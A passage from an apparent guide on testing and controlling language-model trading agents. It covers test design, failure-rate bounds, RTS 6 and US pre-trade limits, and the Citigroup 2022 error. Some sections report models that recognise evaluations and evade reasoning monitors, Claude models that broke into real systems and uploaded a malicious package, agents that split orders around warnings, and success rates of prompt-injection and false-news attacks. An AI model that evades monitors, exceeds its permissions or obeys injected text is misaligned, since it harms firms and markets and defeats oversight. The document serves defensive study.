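The most dependable remedy is to test on data from after the model's knowledge ends. If the example firm tests in early December 2026 and its model's knowledge fades out in June, it can use July to November, which gives about 104 trading days and 2,080 parent orders. But each of the 40 companies will have published results only once or twice in those months, so the firm has at most about 80 results announcements to test on. When the supplier releases a model with more recent knowledge, the usable period shrinks.

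Look-ahead bias also affects stress tests. The FCA praised firms that choose unusually stressed periods of history and quickly add new ones. A famous crash is a poor choice for testing an agent, because the model's training data almost certainly includes how it ended. An agent that buys shares in a replay of March 2020 may be relying on accounts of the recovery. The firm can keep the pattern of prices during the crash, but should change the names, the dates and the ending.

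### Identical inputs and different answers

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI systems on two invented back-office tasks involving alerts about suspicious transactions and faulty data. Each task had 50 cases, and each system attempted each case three or eight times. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every attempt on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For Claude Opus 4, which was tested on 25 cases, the figures were 64% and 20%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

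Some of these differences are harmless, such as looking up two facts in the opposite order, but others matter. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three attempts, so a firm that compared only the decisions would have recorded perfect agreement. However, the log contains a call to the tool for alerting a person only in the first attempt.

The number of attempts also affects the score. If an agent buys 90% of the time and otherwise waits, three independent attempts will all agree about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight will all agree about 43% of the time. A supplier can therefore make a model look more consistent by running fewer attempts, so a firm comparing two models should run both the same number of times.

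Engineers often try to make a model's output consistent by setting the temperature to zero. In Khatchadourian's study, Gemini Flash ran at this setting and still changed its decision on 32% of the transaction cases. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that some models gave identical outputs every time at temperature zero, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so only 12.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, models still wrote the same database queries, but their consistency fell to between 25% and 75% when they answered questions from retrieved documents. The example agent's work is closer to the second task.

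The remaining variation comes largely from rounding differences on the supplier's servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats a single multiplication 1,000 times, so the hardware itself is not random. The paper attributes the variation mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

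According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, standard server software gave 80 different answers when it ran one prompt 1,000 times. Software whose arithmetic did not depend on batch size ran more slowly but gave the same answer every time. A firm that hosts its own model could use such software to replay any past decision exactly. The example firm uses another company's servers, so it would have to persuade that company to adopt the software.

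Some suppliers no longer let customers set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no such setting. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. A firm may therefore request and record a temperature of zero but get the supplier's default. Similarly, the logs in Khatchadourian's study recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the software had never sent the setting.

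Exact repeatability would make an agent easier to investigate but no safer. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time. One system in Khatchadourian's study was perfectly consistent in its tool calls because it never made any. Live news also never matches the test text word for word, so a repeatable agent could still respond differently to two reports of the same event.

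### How much a clean record proves

Because an agent's answers vary, the firm has to estimate how often it goes wrong. Suppose that it makes a bad decision with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

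p ≈ 3/n

If the example agent completes 1,000 runs without a bad decision, the upper bound on its rate of bad decisions is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The agent makes 5,000 decisions a year, so the result is compatible with up to 15 bad ones a year. The true number may well be lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The firm would need 15,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one bad decision a year.

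A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the bound to about 24 bad decisions a year. If the firm corrects the instructions and reruns only the case that failed, the other 999 results no longer count in full, because the corrected agent is a new version and may behave differently in the other cases.

The calculation also assumes that every failure is detected. If the firm uses software to grade the runs and the software misses half of the bad decisions, 1,000 runs with no detected failures are compatible with about 30 bad decisions a year. A person should therefore check a sample of the runs that passed. The firm also needs to define a bad decision before the tests begin, or its staff will be tempted to excuse inconvenient failures.

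In practice, runs are rarely independent. A firm might reach 1,000 by writing 50 news events and running the agent 20 times on each. If the agent misreads share splits, it will probably fail most runs on any event that involves one, and pass all 1,000 if none does. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per event and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs count as about 95 independent ones, which raises the bound to roughly 158 bad decisions a year. If every run on an event gives the same result, they count as only 50, and the bound is about 300. A firm learns much more about the failure rate from running 1,000 different events than from repeating a few.

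Live decisions also depend on each other. One wrong note can affect several days of orders, and news about a whole sector may lead the agent to make the same mistake in ten stocks at once. Fifteen bad orders in the same direction on one afternoon would be a more serious problem for the firm, and possibly for the market, than fifteen spread over a year.

A failure rate measured in random tests does not predict how often an agent will fail when someone is trying to mislead it. An attacker can try many versions of a false news item and publish the one that works, so a flaw that appears once in 10,000 random tests may appear in every attack.

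### Tests that the model can recognise

All of these tests assume that the agent will behave the same way when real money is at stake. A conventional program cannot distinguish a test from live trading unless someone codes it to do so, but a language model may be able to detect a test from the text it reads.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it would behave differently outside the test. These results don't show that it would trade worse there.

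The trading rules make it easier for an agent to recognise a test. A separate test environment usually contains old dates, tidy data and tools that never fail. Some venues also offer dummy securities for testing, and an agent that sees a share called TEST1 can immediately tell it is being tested.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks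 recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

The models in those tests were told to attack computer systems, unlike a trading agent, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an agent would trade recklessly. They are more useful as a warning about test environments. Staff thought they had separated the tests from the outside world and told the models so, but both safeguards failed together. A trading firm should block the route to its venues in the network itself, and have someone check the block by trying to send an order before the agent is tested. It should also never tell the agent that its orders are simulated, because if that statement stayed in the instructions after launch, the live agent might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

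To find out whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the firm can run the same scenarios in two versions, one plainly artificial and the other as realistic as possible. If the agent checks prices before ordering in 99% of the artificial runs but only 90% of the realistic ones, the artificial runs overstate how reliably it checks. Similar results in both versions offer some reassurance, although the agent may have recognised both as tests.

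Shadow running gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. The agent receives a copy of the live data and makes its decisions as usual, but its orders go to a simulator. The news and prices are real, and there is no look-ahead bias because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The main weakness is that the simulator must estimate how the market would have responded to the orders. At €250,000 per order in shares of large companies, that response should usually be small.

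### A test plan for the example agent

The example firm first freezes the version of every item in the inventory entry and writes down what counts as a bad decision. This might be an order on the wrong side of the market, in the wrong quantity, in breach of the instructions or based on a misread document. The firm then runs the tests below, using dummy tools throughout.

| Test | What the firm runs | What a clean result supports |
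|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The order system and execution program, on each venue's own facilities | The software exchanges messages correctly with both venues |
| Recent replay | July to November 2026, about 2,080 decisions | The agent copes with ordinary days without having read about the outcome |
| Invented scenarios | 1,000 different events, once each, including 200 in disorderly markets | No more than about 15 bad decisions a year, if the events are independent and resemble live trading |
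| Repeats | 50 of those events, 20 times each | The agent's decisions, quantities and tool calls are reasonably stable |
| Stress and shutdown | Trading halts, old prices, slow or missing model responses, double the usual load | The agent and its order controls stay orderly, and staff can stop them |
| Shadow running | 50 days of live data, about 1,000 decisions | The agent's behaviour in the other tests was not limited to tests |

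The invented scenarios take the most work. The firm could have another language model draft them, but drafts from one model tend to resemble each other, which brings back the problem of clustered runs. Traders should write some of the scenarios, including events that have surprised people before. Some scenarios should also test whether the agent tries to manipulate prices, because the FCA found that certain firms relied mostly on post-trade surveillance to address conduct risks.

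Passing these tests would justify a small live trial under tight limits, but would not by itself satisfy the first aim of Article 5. To meet that aim, the firm has to rely partly on controls outside the model, and should test the agent and those controls together. ESMA notes that firms with highly complex algorithms may need more extensive tests. This may apply to the example agent, since a supervisor is unlikely to regard its decision-making as simple even though it sends few orders.

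The certificate to the venue is easier to sign, because it covers only the tests against disorderly trading. A truthful one for the example agent might read:

> We tested the version of this agent described in the attached inventory entry, separately from live trading. The tests included 1,000 different scenarios, 200 of them in disorderly markets, and 50 days of live data without live orders. In these tests, the agent and its order controls together sent no orders that would have contributed to disorderly trading. The agent can respond differently to the same information, and our tests do not rule out occasional bad decisions. We rely on the order controls to limit their effect. This certificate does not cover any other version of the model or its instructions.

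The 200 clean runs in disorderly markets put an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the chance of failure in each such situation. The firm could add that figure to its explanation, along with the assumption that the runs are independent. RTS 7 does not require a number, but a number would let the venue compare the example agent with the next agent a member certifies.

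## Setting limits on the orders an agent can send

The example certificate relies on pre-trade controls to limit the effect of the agent's bad decisions. These controls check each order's share, direction, quantity and price but not the agent's reasoning, so they work the same way whether a person, a conventional program or a language model chose the order.

### The five controls in RTS 6

Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to run five controls on orders.

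| Control | What it reads | What it compares this with | What it does on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price | A range around a reference price for that share | Blocks or cancels the order |
| Maximum order value | Price times quantity | A ceiling in money | Blocks the order |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares | A ceiling in shares | Blocks the order |
| Message limit | The number of new orders, changes and cancellations | A ceiling for a period | Stops further messages |
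| Repeated execution throttle | How many times a strategy has run | A preset number | Disables the trading system until a designated employee re-enables it |

Firms need price collars that apply to single orders and collars that apply over a period of time. A collar around the last traded price moves with the market, so an agent that kept buying could push the price up by 2% at a time while every order passed a 3% collar. A firm can prevent this by suspending a parent order once the price has moved too far from its level when the order began.

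The value and volume limits overlap, but the value limit depends on a price. If the price feed fails and the system substitutes zero, an order of any size will pass the value limit, though the volume limit still caps the number of shares.

Message limits count cancellations as well as new orders. A firm should keep a separate route for emergency cancellations, because a malfunctioning agent could use up the allowance and leave the firm unable to cancel the agent's open orders.

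ESMA lets a firm leave out a control that is not pertinent, such as a throttle for a strategy without preset repetition, if the firm justifies this in its yearly self-assessment. Nothing in an agent's code fixes how often it trades, but it can still get stuck in a loop, for example by resending an order because it has not yet received a confirmation, so the throttle is still pertinent. The firm can apply it by counting parent orders.

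Article 15 also requires firms to block orders in instruments that a trader has no permission to trade. For the example agent, the firm checks each order against a list of the agent's 40 shares.

Trading venues run their own price, value and volume checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the UK version of RTS 7, sets these out. According to Wiener Börse's *Pre-trade controls*, the Vienna exchange sets a maximum volume for each instrument and rejects any order above it. ESMA warns firms not to rely solely on these checks. A venue's limits have to suit all its members, and a €5 million order may be normal for a large bank even though it is 20 times the example agent's usual size.

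### The checks in the US Market Access Rule

The Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires broker-dealers to have financial and regulatory controls. One financial control adds up the orders of each customer, or of the firm itself, and rejects any order that would take the total over a preset credit or capital threshold. Another rejects orders that have an inappropriate price or size or appear to be duplicates.

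The regulatory controls must reject orders that break pre-entry rules, such as those on trading halts and short selling. They must also reject orders in securities that the broker-dealer or its customer may not trade, and allow access only to people and accounts that the broker-dealer has approved. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

The US rule does not list message limits or throttles, but unlike RTS 6, it mentions duplicate orders. Checking for exact matches may miss an agent's duplicates, because an agent might order 5,000 shares and then 4,950 for the same reason, whereas a conventional program stuck in a loop usually sends identical orders. A firm could instead flag any second order in the same share and direction within, say, ten minutes.

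The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that the controls must stop a bad order before it enters the market, so sending the order and immediately trying to cancel it does not comply.

The broker-dealer must have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks. If a hedge fund runs an agent through a broker, the fund's own limits may be useful, but they can't replace the broker's limits, which the broker's chief executive certifies each year.

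### The Citigroup error of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the basket's value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

One field on the screen normally showed the basket's true value, but its price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected digits and continued.

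The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK body that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, 65 of these were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" on a final screen that correctly showed about $196 billion remaining.

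The next system rejected seven more orders, worth $7 billion, and passed the remaining $189 billion to an execution algorithm to spread the sales over the day. Other controls suspended 242 of the orders during execution. The trader noticed the error and cancelled everything about 14 minutes after placing the order. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

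The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Citigroup had hard limits on each share but none on the basket's total value. Its New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have stopped the whole basket. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit. That is 69 times the intended trade, so it would not stop a basket 60 times too large. The firm also cut the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million.

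The Nordic flash crash that prompted ESMA's 2024 review of pre-trade controls was part of this episode. Much of the advice in ESMA's 2026 briefing addresses the same weaknesses, though the briefing does not name Citigroup.

### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then proceed. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends adding soft ones. In the US, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* reports that some firms trading bonds had only soft blocks or post-trade checks where the Market Access Rule required hard blocks.

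Under ESMA's definition, a limit is a hard block only if the trading desk cannot lift it by itself. Traders must also be unable to get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA wants firms to code the limits into the algorithm where possible.

A limit in an agent's instructions does not meet this standard, because telling the model never to order more than €500,000 only influences its answers. The firm has to put the limit in the order system, where the agent cannot change it. Many of the trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review already ran such checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's gateway.

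RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but the exception is temporary and limited to a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it, so the agent cannot release its own blocked order.

Soft blocks use the same criteria as hard ones, with lower thresholds. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override them, such as re-entering the order details, and that repeated warnings alert the staff who monitor trading. Citigroup's pop-up required only one click to override, and the bank's auditors had already reported in 2020 that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft limits.

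### Parent orders and child orders

ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both parent and child orders. Suppose the example agent orders 40 times too many shares, so that the parent order is worth €10 million. The execution program would divide it into 24 child orders of about €417,000 each. If the firm checked only the child orders against a €500,000 limit, all 24 would pass.

The firm also has to keep a running total of the child orders, which ESMA asks it to compare with the parent order. If the execution program malfunctions and keeps sending child orders, each of them may be a normal size, and so may the parent order. For a parent order of 5,000 shares, 24 child orders of 208 shares add up to 4,992, so a 25th would bring the total to 5,200 and breach the limit.

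Citigroup had a loop of this kind in May 2021. Its systems generated 1,066,493 child orders in one share, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped them. Months earlier, the firm had switched off a control on parent orders because another system performed the same check. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a software bug caused this change to disable the check for duplicate child orders as well. The monitoring staff received no alert because the alerts came from the disabled control.

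### Choosing the levels

A limit has to be low enough to stop bad orders without blocking sensible ones. ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set limits together, with support from IT. Traders know which order sizes are normal, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal restrictions. The firm must document its method and support it with quantitative data. The FCA found that at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and that some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked.

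ESMA also asks firms to consider the potential impact of "the full range of any trading signals", whether or not the technology behind them is deterministic, and it specifically mentions generative AI. An engineer can often work out the largest order a conventional program could generate, but a language model could output almost any number. Its past orders are therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

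The firm can calculate an order limit from the loss it is willing to accept. If it would accept losing €50,000 on one bad order, and thinks the share could fall 10% before someone notices and sells, the limit is €50,000 / 0.10, or €500,000. It can then use the 1,000 shadow decisions to estimate how often the limit would block sensible orders. If one sensible order was larger than €500,000, the limit would block about five a year. If 20 were larger than €300,000, a €300,000 limit would block about 100 a year.

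RTS 6 lists other factors that should affect a firm's market and credit risk limits, including how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside vendors. Both are reasons for tight limits on a new agent that runs on another company's model.

Firms also tend to loosen their limits over time. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised one of its price controls from 5% to 15%. It did not review the change until after the error two years later. In a separate system, its traders changed a maximum value about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. FINRA's *Market Access* describes similar problems at US firms, including a lack of procedures to ensure that temporary threshold changes were reversed. A firm can avoid this by giving every temporary change an expiry date.

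SEC staff accept that a firm may raise a capital threshold after an order has triggered it, if the firm follows its procedures and records its reasons. They also expect firms to be able to show why they chose each threshold. FINRA's latest findings again include firms that failed to document why they chose their thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

ESMA requires firms to test the controls before use, after major changes and after any event that suggests they are not working. It also expects statistics on how often each control triggers. An engineer at the example firm should send the bad test orders straight to the gateway instead of relying on the agent to generate them, because the agent might never write an order for 500,000 shares, or might refuse when asked. The tests should also follow an order through every system to a simulated venue.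 The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately.

### Three errors by the example agent

For a share priced at €50, the example firm might set these hard limits:

- **Price:** no order more than 3% from the last traded price, no order at all if that price is missing or over a minute old, and suspension of a parent order if the price moves 5% after it begins
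- **Value:** €500,000 for a parent order and €25,000 for a child order
- **Volume:** 10,000 shares for a parent order and 500 for a child order
- **Messages:** 60 a minute
- **Repeated execution:** 40 parent orders a day, after which the system disables the agent

These limits allow about twice the agent's usual order size and number of orders. They would also stop a loop like Citigroup's, because at 600 orders a second the agent would reach its message limit in a tenth of a second.

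Suppose the agent should buy 5,000 shares but orders 500,000, worth €25 million. The order breaches both the value and volume limits, so the order system rejects it before the execution program can split it up. A mistaken order for 9,000 shares, worth €450,000, would pass.

Next, suppose the agent orders the right number of shares but sets a maximum price of €55.20 instead of €50.20. The order is then worth €276,000, well within the value limit, but the price collar stops it because €55.20 is 10.4% above the last traded price. Without the collar, the agent might still have paid close to €50 in a busy market, since €55.20 was only its maximum. The collar matters most when few shares are on offer and the order could push the price up.

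In the third error, the agent reads that a company is about to receive a takeover bid, confuses it with a similarly named company on its list, and saves the mistake in its notes. It then spends the day buying the wrong share in 20 orders of €250,000. All 20 pass the checks because each order is half the maximum size and close to the market price, the agent has permission to trade the share, and the number of orders is normal. The firm ends the day with €5 million of a share it had no reason to buy. If nobody corrects the note, the firm could have €25 million after a week.

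### Limits on position, loss and turnover

To catch the third error, the firm has to look at what its orders add up to.

| Limit | Level for the example agent | Effect on the third error | Do the EU rules require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in one share | €1 million, including unexecuted orders | Blocks the fifth order | Partly: firms must control exposure to individual instruments "where appropriate" |
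| Loss in one day | €50,000 | Disables the agent after a 5% fall on €1 million of shares, or a 1% fall on €5 million | Not by name |
| Turnover in one share | €1.5 million a day | Blocks the seventh order | Not by name |

Article 15 requires firms to set market and credit risk limits, and to automatically block orders that risk breaching thresholds the firm itself chooses. A large firm could set a limit of €100 million for a whole desk, which the agent's €5 million would not breach on its own. Article 17 specifically requires position limits only for derivatives. For shares, it requires continuous monitoring of the firm's exposure but does not require trading to stop at a particular loss.

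The US rule leaves a similar gap. Broker-dealers must set aggregate credit or capital thresholds, but need finer ones, such as a limit for each security, only "where appropriate". For an agent whose main risk is a series of normal-looking orders, a limit for each security seems appropriate under either regime, and a supervisor would have good reason to ask for one.

The example agent's instructions already include a ceiling on each holding, but an agent that has misread its position record could exceed it. The order system therefore needs to calculate the holding itself and include orders that have not yet executed. Each parent order takes two hours, so an agent could send all 20 before the first had finished, and a system that counted only completed trades would detect a breach too late. RTS 6 requires firms to count orders as soon as they send them to a venue. For this limit, the firm should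 go further and count the whole parent order as soon as the agent places it.

The loss limit is slower and less dependable. If the agent buys the wrong share and the price rises or stays flat, the limit never triggers, even though the mistake is serious. It also can't prevent a loss that happens overnight, when the market is closed. But it covers mistakes nobody anticipated, including poor decisions spread across many shares.

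Turnover limits catch an agent that keeps buying and selling the same share. Its position may never exceed €500,000, but it pays trading costs on every order. The limit has to apply to each share separately. An overall turnover limit would not catch the third error, because the agent's total of €5 million is the same as on a normal day.

An agent that misinterpreted news about an industry could still buy €1 million of each of ten related shares. The firm could add a €3 million limit for each sector and a €10 million limit for the agent's total holdings. When the agent reaches a position limit, the system should still allow sales that reduce the holding. An employee should make those sales, since the agent may still rate the shares as worth buying.

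### Why these controls suit an agent

Pre-trade controls carry over to language-model agents better than most other safeguards in the rules, because they do not depend on predicting or understanding the model. An order has only a few fields, and the controls always give the same result for the same order, market data and holdings, regardless of how the news the agent read was worded. Engineers can test values just above and below every limit, but they could never test an agent on every text it might read.

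The limits also make the agent's failure rate less important. The 1,000 clean test runs could not rule out 15 bad decisions a year. The order limit caps those 15 orders at €7.5 million in total, so a 2% loss on all of them would cost at most €150,000. Without the limit, a single order could cost more than €150,000.

A bad order can pass the controls as easily as a good one of the same size. Someone who deliberately misled the agent could use up every limit, so the firm should assume that an attack puts the full amount of its total exposure limit at risk. The controls also cover only orders that pass through the gateway, so the firm has to block any other way for the agent to trade.

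### When the agent receives the warning

A soft block is useful only if the recipient reconsiders the order. When an agent triggers one, the order system might send the model a warning that the order is unusually large and ask for confirmation, and the model would write a reply. In one respect this could work better than at Citigroup, because a model would receive all 711 warnings as text instead of only the first 18.

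Having to enter the order details again, a safeguard ESMA suggests, would achieve little with a model. Retyping makes a person slow down and look at the numbers, but a model can reproduce them in a moment. The model would also assess the warning using the same text that led to the order. If its notes name the wrong takeover target, it may produce a convincing justification for the large order. Or it may get around the warning by splitting a €600,000 order into two of €300,000, which is the kind of slicing that ESMA says hard blocks must prevent.

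A warning to the agent should therefore not count as a soft block. The order should wait until an employee releases it, and expire after perhaps ten minutes if nobody does. With a soft limit of €300,000, the example firm would expect about 100 orders a year to exceed the limit, or two a week, which leaves time to examine each one. If half of all orders triggered a warning, employees would get ten a day and might soon approve them without reading them. A second language model could summarise the case for the employee, but it should not make the decision, because the same misleading news may distort its output too.

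After blocking an order, the system should also hold any further orders from the agent in the same share and direction until an employee has looked at the blocked one. The system should tell the agent plainly that the order has not gone to the market. Otherwise the agent may record 5,000 shares it never bought and later try to sell them.

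## Controlling an agent's tools and the information it reads

The order gateway checks only orders. The example agent could stay within every limit and still email a list of the firm's holdings to someone outside the firm, overwrite a record that staff rely on, or start a program that trades under a different identifier. It could also pass a mistaken conclusion to another agent, which might then act on it.

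The firm therefore needs a list of everything the agent can do besides trade. The example agent has an order tool, price feeds, the firm's position record, news and a notes store. Suppose its developers have also given it email, a way to run code, and a link to a second agent that summarises company reports.

| Tool | What could go wrong | Trading rules that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | A wrong or oversized order | RTS 6 order controls; US Market Access Rule |
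| Price feeds | Old or false prices | Price collars, indirectly |
| Position record | The agent misreads or alters the firm's holdings | RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with data from venues, brokers and clearing firms |
| News and web search | False stories and hidden instructions | None on what an algorithm may read |
| Notes store | A false note distorts later orders | None by name |
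| Email and chat | Disclosure of the firm's positions | Record-keeping and market abuse rules, but no automatic check before a message leaves |
| Running code | A new program trades or damages other systems | RTS 6 if the code trades |
| Second agent | Errors or hidden instructions spread | RTS 6 if the second agent helps to set an order |

Only for orders do the trading rules require an automatic check before the agent's action takes effect.

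Published designs for trading agents often leave the other tools unguarded. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, inspected the released code of seven academic systems. Two of them ran model-written code on the operator's computer without isolating it. The same model also reads news, so a planted headline could cause a program to run on that computer. One of the two also passed a data service's access key to the model whenever a certain download failed. None of the seven can send real orders as released, but a firm that connects one to a broker would inherit its weaknesses.

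### What the security rules require

Article 18 of RTS 6 requires firms to protect their systems against attack and to manage who can access them. Firms must simulate cyber-attacks every year and promptly tell their supervisor about material security breaches. They must also be able to identify everyone with critical access rights, keep their number small and monitor their access.

These duties only partly fit an agent. Access management covers the account the agent uses, so the firm should give the agent its own account rather than a trader's. But the duty to identify and restrict critical users refers to persons. Read literally, it excludes an agent that can change the position record, although it arguably includes the employee who edits the agent's instructions. A careful firm would list both as critical users.

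The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms to limit access to what approved activities need. Its detailed rules adopt the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access its task requires, and they require firms to identify both the people and the systems that use their information. A firm would struggle to justify letting an agent that trades 40 shares edit client records. Smaller firms follow a simplified version of the rules. DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers, which matters when an agent runs on another company's model.

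In the US, the SEC's Regulation S-P requires broker-dealers to safeguard customer information. Amendments that began applying to smaller firms in June 2026 also require a programme for detecting and responding to unauthorised access. The regulation protects customers' data, so an agent that leaked only the firm's own trading plans would not breach it. FINRA's Rule 3110 is broader because it requires supervision of the whole business, but it doesn't specify which tools an agent may have. FINRA does list least-privilege access for "human and non-human accounts" among the effective practices it has seen at firms.

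Most of these rules were designed to keep intruders out, but a web page can mislead an agent that already has valid permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate rights on the outsider's behalf. If a false story on a public website leads the example agent to buy €1 million of a share, nobody has broken into the firm, so the firm's access logs will look normal and it may have no security breach to report. The yearly attack simulation is the most natural place to test for this weakness, but Article 18 does not mention misleading text, so the firm has to add such tests itself.

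### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that the model treats as an instruction. It can happen because the model receives the firm's instructions and the news in the same text. The writer of the injected text needs no access to the firm's systems. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), a paper on crypto trading agents, points out that once an agent can execute trades, untrusted text becomes a way to control those trades.

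In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and found every agent vulnerable. When the attack came through documents or tools instead of from the user, agents built with Google's development kit carried out the attacker's goal 55.7% of the time. Even the most robust agent, Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of the tests. The researchers had refined their attacks for each goal, so these rates describe failure under determined attack rather than in ordinary use.

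Agents were easier to mislead through email, messaging and calendars than through payment and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious injections. This suggests that the example firm has at least as much reason to distrust its email tool as its order tool. Agents built with two of the development kits also tended to carry out a harmful action and then refuse to do it, so a refusal in the agent's log does not prove that the action was not carried out.

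In tests on financial tasks, some models resist attacks much better than others. In *FinVault* (2026), attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time on average against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% of the time against Qwen3-Max. But even with Haiku, attackers could exploit about 26% of the weaknesses built into the tasks. That 26% matters more than the average success rate when an attacker can keep trying.

The most effective defence in these studies was outside the model. *LivePI* (2026) added rules on which tool calls an agent could make and a second layer of checks, and the success rate of its attacks fell to 0%. On a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the defence sent 0.89% of actions for review and blocked 0.11%. If the example agent made ten tool calls for each of its 20 daily orders, the defence would send about two calls a day for review. The real number would probably be higher, because the custom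 rules did not cover many of the tools in those tasks.

A firm also has to check that its blocks work. *APort Vault* (2026), a test that takes place in a simulated bank, includes a level at which the agent has no permission to pay anyone but is instructed to call the transfer tool anyway. This tests the block itself, regardless of how easily the model is persuaded. The example firm could run the same test on its email tool by telling the agent to write to an outside address that the firm controls.

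### False news

A planted story can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. The agent follows its genuine instructions but applies them to false facts, so a filter for suspicious commands will not detect the story.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared the two kinds of attack over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older low-cost model. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the quantity it traded. False information succeeded 62% of the time, against 14% for injected instructions. When they repeated the decisions 150 times without planting anything, none changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results. The 14% figure is weak evidence about the danger to the example agent's email, however, because the agent in the experiment had no tools to misuse.

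More capable models were still vulnerable. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks, about as often as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when a label marked it as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. A firm that labels the fake stories in its own tests could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent is immune. Mixing the false item in with 240 ordinary headlines did not protect the agent either.

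In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three more recent models, each holding 300 shares. After one unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

Selling on such a headline can be reasonable, since a human trader with no time to check might do the same. The models in this experiment could only buy, sell or hold, while the example agent can look for a second report before it decides. The high rates show how models behave when a design leaves out that step. None of the 15 academic designs in the paper both records where a story came from and requires a second source.

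The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. Luna was cautious about two of them, holding its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replying that the report needed confirmation. But all three models sold all their shares after reading a copy of a fake press release from 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases after reading a famous false tweet from 2013, but in 96% after the researchers changed one name in it. Gemini had apparently recognised the original tweet from its training data, so the example firm should test its agent on newly invented hoaxes.

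### Effects on the portfolio

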